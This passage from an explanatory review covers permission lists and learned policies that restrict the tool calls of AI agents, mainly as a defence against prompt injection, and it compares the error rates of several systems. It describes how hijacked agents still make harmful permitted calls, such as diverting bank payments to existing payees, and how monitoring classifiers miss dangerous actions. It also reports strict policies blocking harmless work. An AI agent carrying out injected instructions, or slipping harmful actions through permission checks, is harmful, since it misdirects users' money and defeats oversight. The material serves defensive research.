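These objections apply to AUP as much as to whitelisting, so they can't explain why AUP got further. The most likely explanation is that whitelisting had a single author, who found something he liked better within three months. Practical obstacles probably discouraged others, since anyone who wanted to continue needed reliable object recognition, and few people in 2018 had a household robot to test whitelisting on.

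### Permissions for software agents

Lists of permitted behaviour are now common for AI agents that act by calling software tools, such as a function that sends an email or deletes a file. A permission policy determines which calls go through. This work comes from computer security and doesn't seem to derive from TurnTrout's post. *SkillScope* (2026), for example, starts from the classical principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job.

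These policies mainly guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The harm in the tests therefore comes mostly from hijacked agents, which is a different problem from an agent breaking a vase while doing its proper job.

A list of allowed tool calls is much easier to enforce than a list of allowed effects. A program can read each call exactly and block any unlisted one before it runs, so enforcement doesn't depend on a noisy classifier, and no amount of reward lets the agent override the rule. The list also covers only the agent's own calls, so it gives the agent no reason to stop other people from breaking things.

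A list of permitted calls doesn't specify what each call will do. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a novel may be the same command with a different file name. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on each call. In a set of simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded 44 to 47 percent of the time without the checks, and the official success rate with them was zero. But attackers still diverted payments to the account's existing payees, and each of those payments was a permitted call.

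The problem is worse when the agent's task requires the tool that an attacker wants. *Sapien* (2026) compares simple lists of permitted tools with its more detailed policies, which take account of the agent's earlier actions. The comparison assumes that a hijacked agent can make any call the policy allows. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, the lists blocked 83 to 87 percent of attacks, and the more detailed policies blocked 93 to 95 percent. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task needed, the lists blocked only 32 percent, and the more detailed policies blocked 65 percent.

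#### Learning a policy from harmless runs

The methods most similar to whitelisting learn their policies from records of acceptable behaviour. For *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 harmless runs of each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support system. Their program learned which tools could follow one another, grouped similar inputs and wrote a general pattern for each group. Other limits covered things like running time and the hours of the day. Any call outside the learned policy raised an alert and could stop the agent.

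They then tested the policies on 80 new harmless runs and 20 that should have been stopped. The policies wrongly blocked 8 of the harmless runs and missed 2 of the 20 violations. They also flagged another 6 harmless runs, which had failed because the language model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

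About half of the wrongly blocked runs had unusually long inputs or took far longer than the recorded runs. The rest used unrecorded tool sequences, which a strict whitelist would also block. Abaev and colleagues say that covering every harmless variation is impractical, and that generalizing more broadly weakens the policy.

Their patterns show how this weakening happens. Ten recordings produced a rule for writing files that accepted any text, while sixty produced a much tighter one. A plain whitelist only grows as recordings accumulate, but here the program infers a general rule, which is too broad when there are too few recordings. One of their sample policies is meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but as printed it includes a third option that matches any text file whose path has no spaces.

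In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Iqbal and their co-authors (2026) also learned from attacks. They collected 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks across seven agents. A classifier examines the order of the calls and where each input came from, because an attacker's account number has to reach the agent through some outside source. If the classifier is unsure, the program checks a list of values from earlier harmless runs, such as known recipients. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with what the user asked for.

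| System | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases let through | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian | 10% of runs | 10% of runs | Abaev and colleagues |
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | 3.6% of runs | 3.2% of runs | Sequeira and Iqbal |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-built detectors | 10.7% of runs | 4.7% of runs | Sequeira and Iqbal |

The tests differ, so the rows for the two systems aren't directly comparable. In the best version of Agent-Sentry, the list of known values settled only 0.8 percent of decisions. The classifier settled 96 percent, and it had been given examples of both harmful and good behaviour. The low error rates are therefore little evidence of how well a list of permitted things would work alone. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that a fake invoice may get through if it resembles a real one but has the attacker's account number.

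#### Choosing what to permit

Records don't always show what the rule should be. In one trial in *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a language model recovered eight of nine access rules exactly from logs. It missed the other, according to the paper, because a broader rule fitted the log's 54 records equally well.

Giving an agent only what it needs doesn't always determine which permissions to grant either. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), about 30 to 33 percent of tasks in Microsoft's Graph interface have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. These sets allow different operations, so somebody still has to choose between them.

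Researchers haven't agreed on how to judge the results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. *Ajar* (2026) proposes scoring a defence by how closely the calls it allows match the calls a task needs.

Strict rules often block agents' actions. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents met at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 trials under a strict security policy. Agents that ran into the limits on network access made about ten attempts on average. On tasks that the restrictions affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones, although this doesn't prove that the blocks caused the failures.

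People who find a policy too strict tend to loosen it a great deal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything.

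This casts doubt on TurnTrout's plan to let an agent ask for additions to its whitelist. A low rejection rate could mean that most requests were harmless, but the broad rules suggest that many people mainly wanted the questions to stop.

Anthropic has since made a classifier the default for most users, so a program now judges many of the calls. According to company figures cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones. In an independent test of 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed considerably more, partly because it didn't check edits to files.
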